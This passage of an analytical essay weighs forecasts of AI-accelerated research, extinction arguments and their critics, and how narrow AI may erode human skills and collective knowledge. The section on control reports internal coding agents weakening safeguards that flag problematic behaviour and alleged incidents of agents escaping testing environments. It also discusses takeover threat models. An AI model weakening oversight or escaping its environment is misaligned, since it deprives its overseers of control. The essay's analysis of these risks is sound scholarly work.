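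METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look so far at whether this has begun. Its central finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

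OpenAI describes a similar change. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

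Models are noticeably worse at that kind of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If judgement improves as quickly as coding did, people will not be needed to direct the research for long. Otherwise, AI companies may have thousands of fast assistants but still depend on people to think of good experiments.

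Two forecasts from November 2026 show that informed people read this evidence very differently. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel thinks that by 2030 automated research will have produced AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Models had improved very quickly at work that a computer can check, and Patel came to believe that they would improve at AI research in the same way.

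In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, puts the same chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In 2025, Erdil argued on Patel's podcast that clever software would not be enough for an explosion, since research also needs computing power for experiments.

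In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agrees with the sceptics that models lack some basic abilities to learn, that this makes them less productive, and that people who think GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work are "totally wrong". His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs. That may be true, but the test-design result is evidence against it.

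Other forecasters expect even faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that in 2027 AI will reach the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. METR's report on Anthropic influenced their forecasts most, so the two are not independent evidence.

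The forecasts are too far apart to give a date, and they use different thresholds. Patel's is matching the best experts, which is lower than Bostrom's, greatly exceeding them. But even Erdil, the most cautious of these forecasters, gives a one in five chance of something close to superintelligence within little more than two years. That makes the first premise of the extinction claim worth taking seriously, though it remains unsettled.

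### Do today's methods of control carry over?

If superintelligence came that soon, developers would have to control it with methods similar to today's. One of the main ones is alignment training, which rewards or corrects a model until it behaves as its developers intend. Training can't cover every situation a model will meet, so developers need the model's good behaviour in training to carry over to new situations.

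Anthropic researchers have found that good behaviour taught in one setting sometimes carries over to another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about well-behaved AI also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, improving its test score but not its results in separate audits.

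Jack Lindsey is less optimistic overall in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some kinds of training carry over better than others. Together, the two accounts suggest that developers can influence how a model behaves in new situations, but not yet reliably. A superintelligence would meet many situations that its training hadn't covered, including being able to overpower its developers.

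In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

People who work with the strongest models seem worried too. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

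This is a news report about what employees believe, and outsiders can't inspect the models. But these employees have seen evidence that nobody else has, and companies lose money when they hold back a product. Some failures are also public. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. It also reports that California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which the state alleges that agents escaped their testing environments.

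None of these incidents came close to a takeover, and people found out about them afterwards. They count against the assumption that a system in testing will stay where its developers put it. They don't show that the agents wanted power, since an agent may get around a safeguard just because it is in the way of finishing a task. But the argument for extinction doesn't depend on malice, only on a system that treats human control as an obstacle and is strong enough to remove it.

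Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. Better ways of grading models' work should help for the next few generations of models, and after that the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves. That plan requires people to trust the systems' answers when doing so is most dangerous.

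Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how reassuring it is that today's models are mostly nice. This is real evidence, because developers did produce that behaviour. But today's models have little to gain from behaving badly, so they haven't been tested in the situation that matters here, where a model has much to gain from it.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most developed reply to all this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect people to adopt it gradually and keep control of it, as happened with electricity and the internet. They count those technologies as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

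They argue that inventing a method can be quick, but building useful products with it and getting organisations to adopt them take decades. Factories had electric motors long before they gained much from them, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals, courts and banks have good reason to be at least as slow with AI, since a mistake there can ruin somebody's life.

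Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same caution will help keep AI under control. Companies won't put a system in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable in less important jobs, and a machine that followed instructions as literally as the paper-clip maker would fail in those jobs, long before anyone gave it a factory to run. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect safety to depend wholly on a model's values. Engineers can limit what a system can access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, as they do with other dangerous equipment.

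The events of 2026 support a good part of this. OpenAI's figures show the gap between test results and real work that Narayanan and Kapoor had emphasised. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work was needed to understand them fully. If Axios is right, AI companies are also holding back models they don't trust, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

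Other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's case now look weaker. They thought there were few real-world mental tasks at which AI would far outperform trained people, but AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also does little to delay an intelligence explosion, which could happen inside a few companies that adopt their own products immediately. The agents that weakened OpenAI's safeguards were internal, so their deployment didn't depend on cautious customers.

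Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema in 2023, argue that people would have plenty of warning. AI depends on humans for electricity, chips, buildings and repairs, so a superintelligence that killed everyone would soon stop working. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, from the mines to the data centres. The essay treats each major step on the way there as a checkpoint at which people could intervene:

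- Companies would have to automate mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, including the supply chains that connect them.
- Robots would have to improve enormously, and Richards and colleagues expected robotics to lag well behind software.
- Governments would have to give AI autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, if it were to kill people directly.
- People would have to keep approving new data centres and the energy to run them.

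The prediction about robots has held up so far. Erdil, for example, expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. No country has anything like a fully automated economy, which is the strongest reason to doubt that a machine could wipe people out in the next year or two and carry on without them.

But a checkpoint only protects people if somebody stops there. Each step towards automation makes money for whoever takes it first, and a company that paused would worry about its rivals. A superintelligence that understood its dependence on people could also cooperate until it no longer needed them, so this dependence may only postpone the danger. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that AI would manipulate people into building what it needs. They propose training people and developing software to resist manipulation, as firms do against email scams. That is sensible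 for today's AI, but training seems unlikely to work against an AI much cleverer than the people who designed the course.

One of their examples supports the opposing view. To show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive, they cite the Late Devonian period, when spreading plants changed the atmosphere and are believed to have helped cause a mass extinction. People who fear an indifferent superintelligence expect its factories to cause extinction in much the same way, by changing the environment without any hostility toward the species that die.

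Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun make another argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), that AI has no reason to seek power. They say humans want to survive and dominate because evolution favoured ancestors who did, whereas engineers design AI and need not give it those drives. This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to have an animal's instincts. But Russell's coffee-fetching robot had a reason to avoid being switched off even though it had no survival instinct. Engineers also don't design a modern model's aims directly. They train the model and then look at how it behaves, and Lindsey's account suggests that the result often isn't what they wanted.

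Dennett and Eisikovits dismissed superintelligence more briefly, assuming that AI would stay far from broad judgement. Eisikovits wrote in 2023 that AI carried out specific tasks and was far from being able to plan the chain of goals that a catastrophe would require. That is no longer a safe assumption, since agents now plan and finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The two were right that judgement would be harder than specific tasks, as METR's results on test design confirm, but for many kinds of planning the gap now looks like years at most. This weakens their confidence that nothing worse is coming, but not their worry that people will lose skills.

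### Multiplying the steps

Sceptics often point out that extinction requires several things to happen, and that a story can sound convincing at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. If an outcome needs five steps, and each has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. At 80% each, it falls to about 33%, so someone could find every step towards extinction "very likely" and still think extinction less likely than not.

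The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, published a chain of this kind in 2025, in a critique of Soares and Yudkowsky's book:

| Step | Adelstein's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody builds superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not align them | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods fail as well | 30% |
| People do not shut the system down after a near miss | 40% |
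| The system is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

Multiplying these gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. Adelstein is far more optimistic than Soares and Yudkowsky, mostly because of the three middle steps. The result is still about a one in 39 chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, which is much more risk than people would accept from an airline.

The usual objection to multiplying the estimates is that the steps are correlated. Multiplication is valid only if each estimate takes full account of the steps before it, which people find hard. For example, if ordinary training had failed to align a superintelligence, that would suggest alignment is difficult, so more sophisticated methods would be more likely to fail too.

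A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose alignment has a 30% chance of being hard and a 70% chance of being easy, and each of the two methods fails 90% of the time if it is hard and 4% of the time if it is easy. Each method then has about a 30% chance of failing overall, as in Adelstein's chain. But the chance that both fail is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.04², or about 24%, rather than the 9% found by multiplying 30% by 30%. With the other steps unchanged, the final figure rises from 2.6% to about 7%.

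The chance that every step in a chain happens can't be higher than the chance of its least likely step, however strongly the steps are correlated. If there were a 99% chance that people would shut down a dangerous system in time, the chance of extinction by this route would be at most 1%.

The result also depends on which outcome somebody breaks into steps. Adelstein lists what has to go wrong for extinction to happen, but a pessimist could list what has to go right for humanity to survive: developers find a method that works, they notice if it stops working, every leading company uses it, no government or thief runs a copy without it, and it keeps working for each new generation of AI. At 80% each, those five steps give humanity a 33% chance of survival. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether survival or extinction needs special explanation. That depends on how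 hard alignment is and how many chances people get to correct a mistake.

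## How could narrow AI weaken human judgement and understanding?

Tools less capable than a superintelligence, or even a chatbot, could erode human judgement and understanding. A driver who follows a satnav everywhere may never learn the way, even though the satnav works perfectly and has no aims of its own. People who worry about this kind of harm have described several ways that narrow AI could weaken a person's skills or reduce what a whole society knows.

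### Tools that leave a skill behind

David Krakauer's fear of apps grew out of his admiration for older tools. The psychologist Donald Norman used the term "cognitive artifacts" for objects that store, display or process information, such as maps and calendars. In his essay for Nautilus, Krakauer divided these into two kinds. A complementary artifact leaves its users more capable after they put it away. For example, expert users of the abacus, a frame of sliding beads for doing sums, eventually move imaginary beads in their heads instead. A competitive artifact also makes people more capable while they use it, but without it they are no better than when they started. Krakauer put calculators, satnavs and the machine learning behind apps in this group.

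In a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher compares the abacus with the calculator. He explains that an abacus shows its user a procedure, which the user can learn to carry out without the beads. A calculator hides its procedure, so people can use one for twenty years and still be unable to multiply 1,237 by 456.

Danaher thinks most tools fall somewhere on a spectrum between these two. He also thinks Krakauer's examples of complementary artifacts are all like the training wheels on a child's bicycle, which are useful until the child can balance. A notepad and pen are different because Danaher expects to need them for the rest of his life, though they don't do any of his thinking for him. He could think without them, but he thinks much better when he can write down ideas and draw the connections between them.

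According to *Cognitive Debt* (2026), an AI interaction is complementary if it makes a person better at doing the task unaided. A chatbot that quizzes a student on her French verbs would pass this test. Danaher's notepad might fail it, since years of using it needn't make him any better at thinking without one. The test works well for checking whether someone has become independent of a tool, but people can depend on a tool and still do the thinking themselves.

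Danaher also asks whether competitive tools are bad in themselves or only when people use too many of them. He assumes the latter, because people should be happy to hand over some tasks.

Krakauer has since changed the theory so that one tool can have either effect. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, describes a user with two numbers. Competence, c, is how well the user would do the task without the tool, from 0 to 1. Reliance, x, is the share of the steps that the user hands over to it. Competence then changes like this:

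change in c = r(1 − x)(τ − c) − μxc

The first part is learning from the steps the user still does, at a speed set by r. The second is forgetting, at a speed set by μ. The tool's transparency, τ, is how much of its working a user could reconstruct in their head. It is close to 1 for a map or an abacus and much lower for a satnav.

If learning and forgetting are equally fast, competence settles at (1 − x)τ, where x is the share of steps a person hands over to the tool and τ is the tool's transparency. Someone who hands over half the steps ends up with a competence of 0.5 if the tool is fully transparent, but only 0.2 if its transparency is 0.4.

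Krakauer also assumes that people are much more tempted to use a tool once their competence drops below a certain level. A poor navigator who uses the satnav gets less practice, becomes worse at navigating and uses it more often. This feedback can produce two stable outcomes for people with the same tool. With the values Krakauer chose, skilled users lose their skill once the tool's availability passes about 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they don't recover it until availability falls below about 0.38. Between those points, people keep the skill if they learned it before using the tool, but never acquire it if they started with the tool. Krakauer therefore wants schools to teach arithmetic before calculators, and programming before coding agents.

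Nobody has measured all the quantities in this model in one group of people, so the thresholds are only illustrations. Krakauer's conclusion that a tool which hides its working ruins even experts' skills is close to an assumption, because his calculation limits everyone's starting competence to what the tool reveals. A taxi driver with thirty years' knowledge of a city would start using a satnav with hardly more competence than a tourist. The conclusion also fits calculators poorly, since they hide their working at least as thoroughly as satnavs do, yet Krakauer expects adults who learned arithmetic first to keep it. His point about the order of learning is more convincing, because it depends only on the feedback between low skill and high reliance.

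Krakauer places language models in both groups. People who work through a model's answer and check it use the model as a coach, while people who accept the answer unchecked become dependent. The effect therefore depends largely on whether people check, and they often have good reasons not to.

### Handing over control one sensible step at a time

Daniel Dennett's essay for Edge describes how people could give up control of their affairs without deciding to. It makes little sense now to do a long calculation on paper when a calculator is faster and almost never wrong, to memorise train times that are on one's phone, or to read a map while the satnav is working.

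Using a convenient tool can then become a duty. Dennett expected diagnostic systems to become more reliable than any human doctor, and thought doctors would be morally obliged to use them. A doctor who overruled the machine and was wrong could expect to be sued for malpractice. He saw no profession that was clearly safe from this, and imagined people still practising law and science in the way that some still knit sweaters by hand.

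A hypothetical example shows how strong the pressure to rely on a machine can be. Suppose a machine misdiagnoses 50 patients in every 1,000 and a doctor misdiagnoses 100, and they never get the same patient wrong. They disagree about 150 patients, and the machine is right about 100 of those. Unless the doctor can tell which cases are which, she should follow the machine every time. If every doctor reasons this way, they will soon stop diagnosing, although none of them wanted that. A doctor who could spot even some of the machine's 50 mistakes would still save lives, but she is unlikely to keep that ability if she never makes a diagnosis herself.

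Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing the drudgery of thinking to machines, as long as people avoid the two dangers he feared, which were overrating the machines and losing their own skills. He thought the temptation to overrate machines was very hard to resist, because people have credited them with understanding ever since Eliza, a simple early chatbot. Either danger can arise without the other. If a skilled doctor trusts Alan Bundy's diagnosis system with a disease outside its range, the patient could be harmed. A doctor with no illusions about the system can still lose the skill of diagnosis, and the harm may not appear until the system goes down.

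As an AI system becomes more reliable, people are more justified in trusting it, but they also have less reason to practise, so their skills fade. This makes them more likely to overrate the system, because it often takes an expert to notice that a confident answer is wrong.

### Practice in judging and choosing

Nir Eisikovits applies the point about practice to judgement. He writes in Scientific American that people may get worse at judgements such as whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch.

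Judgement may be harder to recover than arithmetic. Someone who has forgotten long division can look up the method, but no book contains a method for telling which of two applicants will still be patient with customers after a year. Managers who learn to predict this do so by hiring people and seeing how they turn out. When software ranks the applicants, managers mostly learn from the results how good the software is, rather than how to judge applicants themselves.

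Eisikovits doesn't explain how far practice in one kind of judgement carries over to another. Choosing films every evening may not make a manager better at hiring, and letting an app choose the films may leave more time for important decisions. His argument is strongest where people hand over nearly all judgements of one kind to AI, as a bank might with its loan decisions.

He has two other worries. The first is that recommendation software reduces the part chance plays in people's lives, because its purpose is to predict what they will like. A reader may be as good at choosing as ever and still never come across the odd book that would have changed her tastes. The second is about writing. A teacher sets an essay on *Macbeth* because writing one makes pupils think, and if a chatbot produces the essay, she loses one of her main ways of teaching them to think.

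Narrow AI can also do harm without weakening a skill. Danaher cites the philosopher Evan Selinger, who argues that some activities are valuable because the person doing them is present and means it. If a man's phone automatically tells his wife that he loves her, he may still be able to write the message himself, but the message loses its point because he didn't.

Krakauer's 2026 model goes furthest, extending the loss of judgement to the choice of goals. He divides the work in any task into remembering, carrying out steps, and deciding what to aim for and how to get there. A satnav does most of this work for a driver, but the driver still picks the destination. Krakauer argues that when people are unsure what they want and a tool is better at deciding, the quickest way to finish the task is to let the tool set the goal, which makes the person its instrument. He thinks this shift is hard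 to undo because nobody could reconstruct such a large system's reasoning in their own head.

That argument measures success by how quickly somebody reaches the goal, and it assumes that the right goal already exists. This works fairly well for a patient who wants to know which treatment to aim for, but badly for a school leaver choosing a career, who partly forms her aims by trying things and changing her mind. Letting software choose would save her time, but she would have used that time to work out what she wants. Krakauer's model leaves this out, so it may understate what people lose when they hand over the choice of goals.

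### When a whole society learns less

People can decide that the convenience of AI is worth the loss of their own skills, but they are less likely to consider what other people lose. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. It starts from the idea that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how shares and bonds work and when she will want her money back. People usually learn both kinds of knowledge at once, by working through their own problems.

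The model has many people, divided into communities that Acemoglu and colleagues call islands. Each person lives for one period and tries to estimate two numbers: a common number, which is the same for everybody and represents general knowledge, and their own number, which represents their situation. People choose how much effort, e, to put into learning, at a cost of e^α/α, where α is greater than 1. The effort improves their estimate of their own number. It also adds a tiny amount to the island's shared estimate of the common number, which the next generation inherits. The AI only gives each person an estimate of their own number. A program that covered only investments could do this, so the argument doesn't depend on general-purpose AI.

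Nobody in the model has a selfish reason to add to general knowledge, because each person's contribution is too small to benefit them noticeably. Economists call this an externality. Acemoglu and colleagues compare it to the situation of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. She gains a working system, but if she also explains the bug on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, most of the benefit of the explanation goes to strangers. General knowledge is therefore a by-product of effort that people make for private reasons, and good personal advice from an AI removes much of their reason to make that effort.

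General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases appear and markets change. In slightly simplified notation, it follows this rule:

1 / (next period's knowledge) = 1 / (X + A) + D

X is the precision of what the island knows now, A is what people's efforts add, and D is how much the world changes between periods. Suppose X is 5 and D is 0.1. If people add 5, then 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 0.2, and next period's precision is 1/0.2, which is 5 again. If they add nothing, precision falls to 3.3 next period and 2.5 the period after.

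Falling knowledge then discourages effort further, because in this model facts about one's own situation are useless without general knowledge. Whether the decline stops depends largely on the elasticity of effort, ε, which equals 1/(α − 1). This is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for extra effort falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 34%, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.

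The number 4 comes from comparing two quantities when almost no general knowledge (X) is left. The effort needed to keep knowledge from shrinking is proportional to X², while the effort people actually make is proportional to X^(ε/2), so the exponents are equal when ε is 4. Halving X cuts the effort needed to a quarter. If ε is 2, people still make half their earlier effort, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, they make only an eighth, and knowledge shrinks towards zero.

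| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of the AI | General knowledge in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 4 | Any level short of perfection | Survives, but at a lower level the more accurate the AI is |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Stays high if it starts high enough; otherwise disappears |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Disappears, wherever it starts |

Acemoglu and colleagues call the disappearance of general knowledge "knowledge collapse". Before that point, more accurate AI can make people better off, because it improves their decisions more than the loss of knowledge harms them, but beyond a certain accuracy it makes them worse off. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot". A government could reach it by suspending AI recommendations until people had rebuilt their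 knowledge, then permanently limiting the recommendations' accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, think this is nearly unworkable, since no company wants to make its own product worse and no country wants to go first.

Kallel and El Louadi also complain that people on social media presented the paper as mathematical proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. The proof holds only under certain conditions, some of which are doubtful.

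The elasticity is the most important of these. Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure it, and a value of 4 would be hard to reach. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary a great deal between fields. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they won't give up learning just because a machine answers well. Somebody looking up a fact for a casual argument has no such reason to make an effort. The model allows for such differences, because compulsory training makes effort less elastic.

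The assumption that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge is also very strong. A patient who takes the right pill gets better without knowing any pharmacology. Acemoglu and colleagues could answer that the AI still relies on people who know pharmacology, and they do say that AI models depend on human discoveries. But the basic model leaves out this dependence, because it keeps the AI's accuracy fixed however little people know.

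In the basic model, AI never adds to general knowledge. This assumption is false for some fields. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has given biologists a great deal of general knowledge. The theorems that AI has recently proved are general knowledge too. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that AI produces a steady supply of new general knowledge. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. This result assumes that the supply from AI stays fixed as the advice improves. If better AI also makes more discoveries, as seems likely, general knowledge could grow.

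Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same age and learns for the same reason. Real societies have teachers, senior colleagues and grandmothers, who pass on what they know because they care about the young or about their own reputations. AI advice doesn't remove those reasons, so these people's teaching would keep knowledge above zero. This is a good objection to the prediction of total collapse within a generation, but it is weaker over a longer period, because today's grandmothers learned what they know when they were young. If the young stop learning now, there will be far fewer experts in forty years to teach the next generation.

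Total collapse therefore looks unlikely, and the milder result deserves more attention. In the basic model, general knowledge shrinks as AI advice improves, even when effort is not very elastic, and no individual has a reason to prevent it. Better sharing of what people learn, for example through forums and professional networks, always helps in this model. Using AI for that sharing calls for caution. A companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that specialised systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, but that replacing them with one global system worsens learning in at least one respect.

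### Did people not say the same about writing?

The oldest objection to these worries is that people had them about writing. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will "produce forgetfulness in the minds of those who learn to use it". He says they will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. Hardly anyone now wishes that writing had never caught on. Danaher observes that books preserve knowledge far better than oral tradition did, and that they changed what was worth remembering. Kallel and El Louadi add that fears about printing, the telephone and the internet also proved unfounded, and argue that this record should make people less confident in the next such warning.

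Critics of the worriers also often point out that Plato put his warning about writing in writing. Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, is similarly known for writing a book in praise of scribes in 1492 and then having it printed. Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble* rightly calls this argument a non sequitur. Using a technology doesn't show that someone's reservations about it are wrong.

The historical record is better evidence, but it covers two separate predictions. Socrates predicted that writing would make people use their memories less, and he may well have been right, since few people today can recite an epic poem. He also implied that they would be worse off, but that looks wrong. The history of writing therefore gives us little reason to doubt that tools can weaken skills, though it does give us a reason to doubt that losing a skill always matters.

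Norman argued that cognitive artifacts, such as to-do lists, change the task and don't simply strengthen or replace a mental ability. Someone without a list has to remember what to do, while someone with one has to write it, keep it somewhere and look at it at the right moment. The result may be the same, but comparing people's memories before and after they started using a list would miss most of the change.

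The novelist R. Scott Bakker, whom Danaher quotes, turned this into an objection to Krakauer. He argues that tools change the whole environment in which people think, and that Plato couldn't have foreseen how writing would change it. Krakauer likewise can't know which trade-offs AI will bring. Bakker also suggests that writing was a competitive artifact by Krakauer's own definition, and it turned out well, so the fact that a tool is competitive doesn't show whether it is bad.

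Bakker is right about the label, but he overstates how little people can know in advance. A hospital can work out which skills its staff would need if the diagnostic system failed, without predicting the future of civilisation. Danaher replies that embracing a technology because its effects are uncertain is as naive as rejecting it for that reason. Bakker also argues, in a passage that Synthetic Zero reproduces, that human judgement relies on shortcuts that suited our ancestors' surroundings but fail as people change their surroundings and themselves. He compares this to habitat destruction. If he is right, people have more to fear from a new mental environment than Krakauer thought.

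One of Danaher's two further replies to the argument from history is that past success doesn't guarantee success next time. That is enough to answer anyone who thinks the *Phaedrus* settles the matter, but it gives no positive reason to expect AI to be different. Kallel and El Louadi give one. Earlier tools mostly stored or passed on the results of human reasoning, while AI agents can do the reasoning itself. This contrast is slightly overstated, since calculators already did some reasoning for people, though only in arithmetic. The philosopher Andy Clark stresses continuity. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is human nature to build thinking systems that combine people with tools. Danaher's notepad fits that description well, but the driver who follows his satnav without question contributes much less to the combination.

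Danaher also replies that when writing took over much of the work of memory, people could turn to other mental tasks. If machines become better at every mental task, there may be none left to turn to. He compares humans to flightless birds on an island that predators haven't reached yet.

This reply doesn't work for narrow AI, which by definition leaves most tasks to people. The reply becomes stronger as AI becomes more general, but it still depends on the assumption that something is worth doing only if people are the best at it. Chess is a counterexample, because computers have beaten the best human players for decades and people still study and enjoy the game. But chess differs from a task like preparing a tax return, which people usually just want finished.

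## What do experiments show about learning and skill?

The erosion claim depends on two assumptions, that abilities fade when people stop using them and that they never form without practice. Researchers have tested both on pupils, programmers and doctors. They have fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI does their practice for them. The evidence that AI erodes existing skills comes largely from one study of doctors in Poland, and nobody has shown that either kind of loss lasts.

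Good work done with AI is weak evidence of learning or skill. If a pupil's homework improves when she uses a chatbot, she may be learning more or less than before, and only a test without the chatbot can show which.

### Better results while the AI is on

AI often improves the work people do with it. For example, doctors looking for bowel cancer can use narrow AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Researchers judge the doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Randomised trials have consistently found that AI raises this rate, especially by catching very small growths, according to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026).

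The gain from AI can be small. Across the 17,604 colonoscopies in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without it. They found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about equally often either way. Long-term studies have not yet shown whether catching more tiny growths prevents deaths.

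### Learning less from practice

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on learning at a large high school in Turkey, giving AI to some maths classes and not to others (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand pupils had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's maths. In each session a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam with no books or laptops.

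Only the practice period differed between classes. Some pupils had their notes and textbook. Others also had an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A third group had a tutor built on the same model, but its instructions contained the teachers' solutions and a list of common mistakes, and told it to give hints instead of answers. These are the average marks, adjusted for the pupils' earlier grades:

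| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with pupils who practised with a textbook, those who used the ordinary chatbot scored almost 50% higher in practice but about a sixth lower on the exam. Pupils who used the tutor scored more than twice as high in practice, but their exam marks were not detectably different from those of the textbook group.

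Pupils most often asked the ordinary chatbot "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only about half the time. Its errors do not seem to explain the poor exam results, though. Bastani and colleagues matched each exam problem to a similar practice problem, and found that the chatbot's errors of logic in practice made little difference to how its users did in the exam. They concluded that pupils had mainly used it as a crutch. Today's models would rarely get such problems wrong, which gives pupils even less reason to work them out.

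The pupils misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it. This supports the erosion claim, because people are unlikely to correct a loss they haven't noticed.

However, the pupils took the exam straight after the practice. The experiment shows that they learned less than they could have in that hour, but it doesn't show that their maths got worse.

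Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. More than half had at least seven years' experience. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

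In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The average programmer with AI did worse than about three quarters of those without it. They describe the gap as 17%, though 4.15 points out of 27 is nearer 15%. The AI did not save a significant amount of time, because some people spent so long writing questions to it. The averages were about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without.

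The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors and had to fix them, while those with AI typically ran into one. This is a problem for companies that want people to check AI-written code, because that is the skill in which the AI users fell furthest behind.

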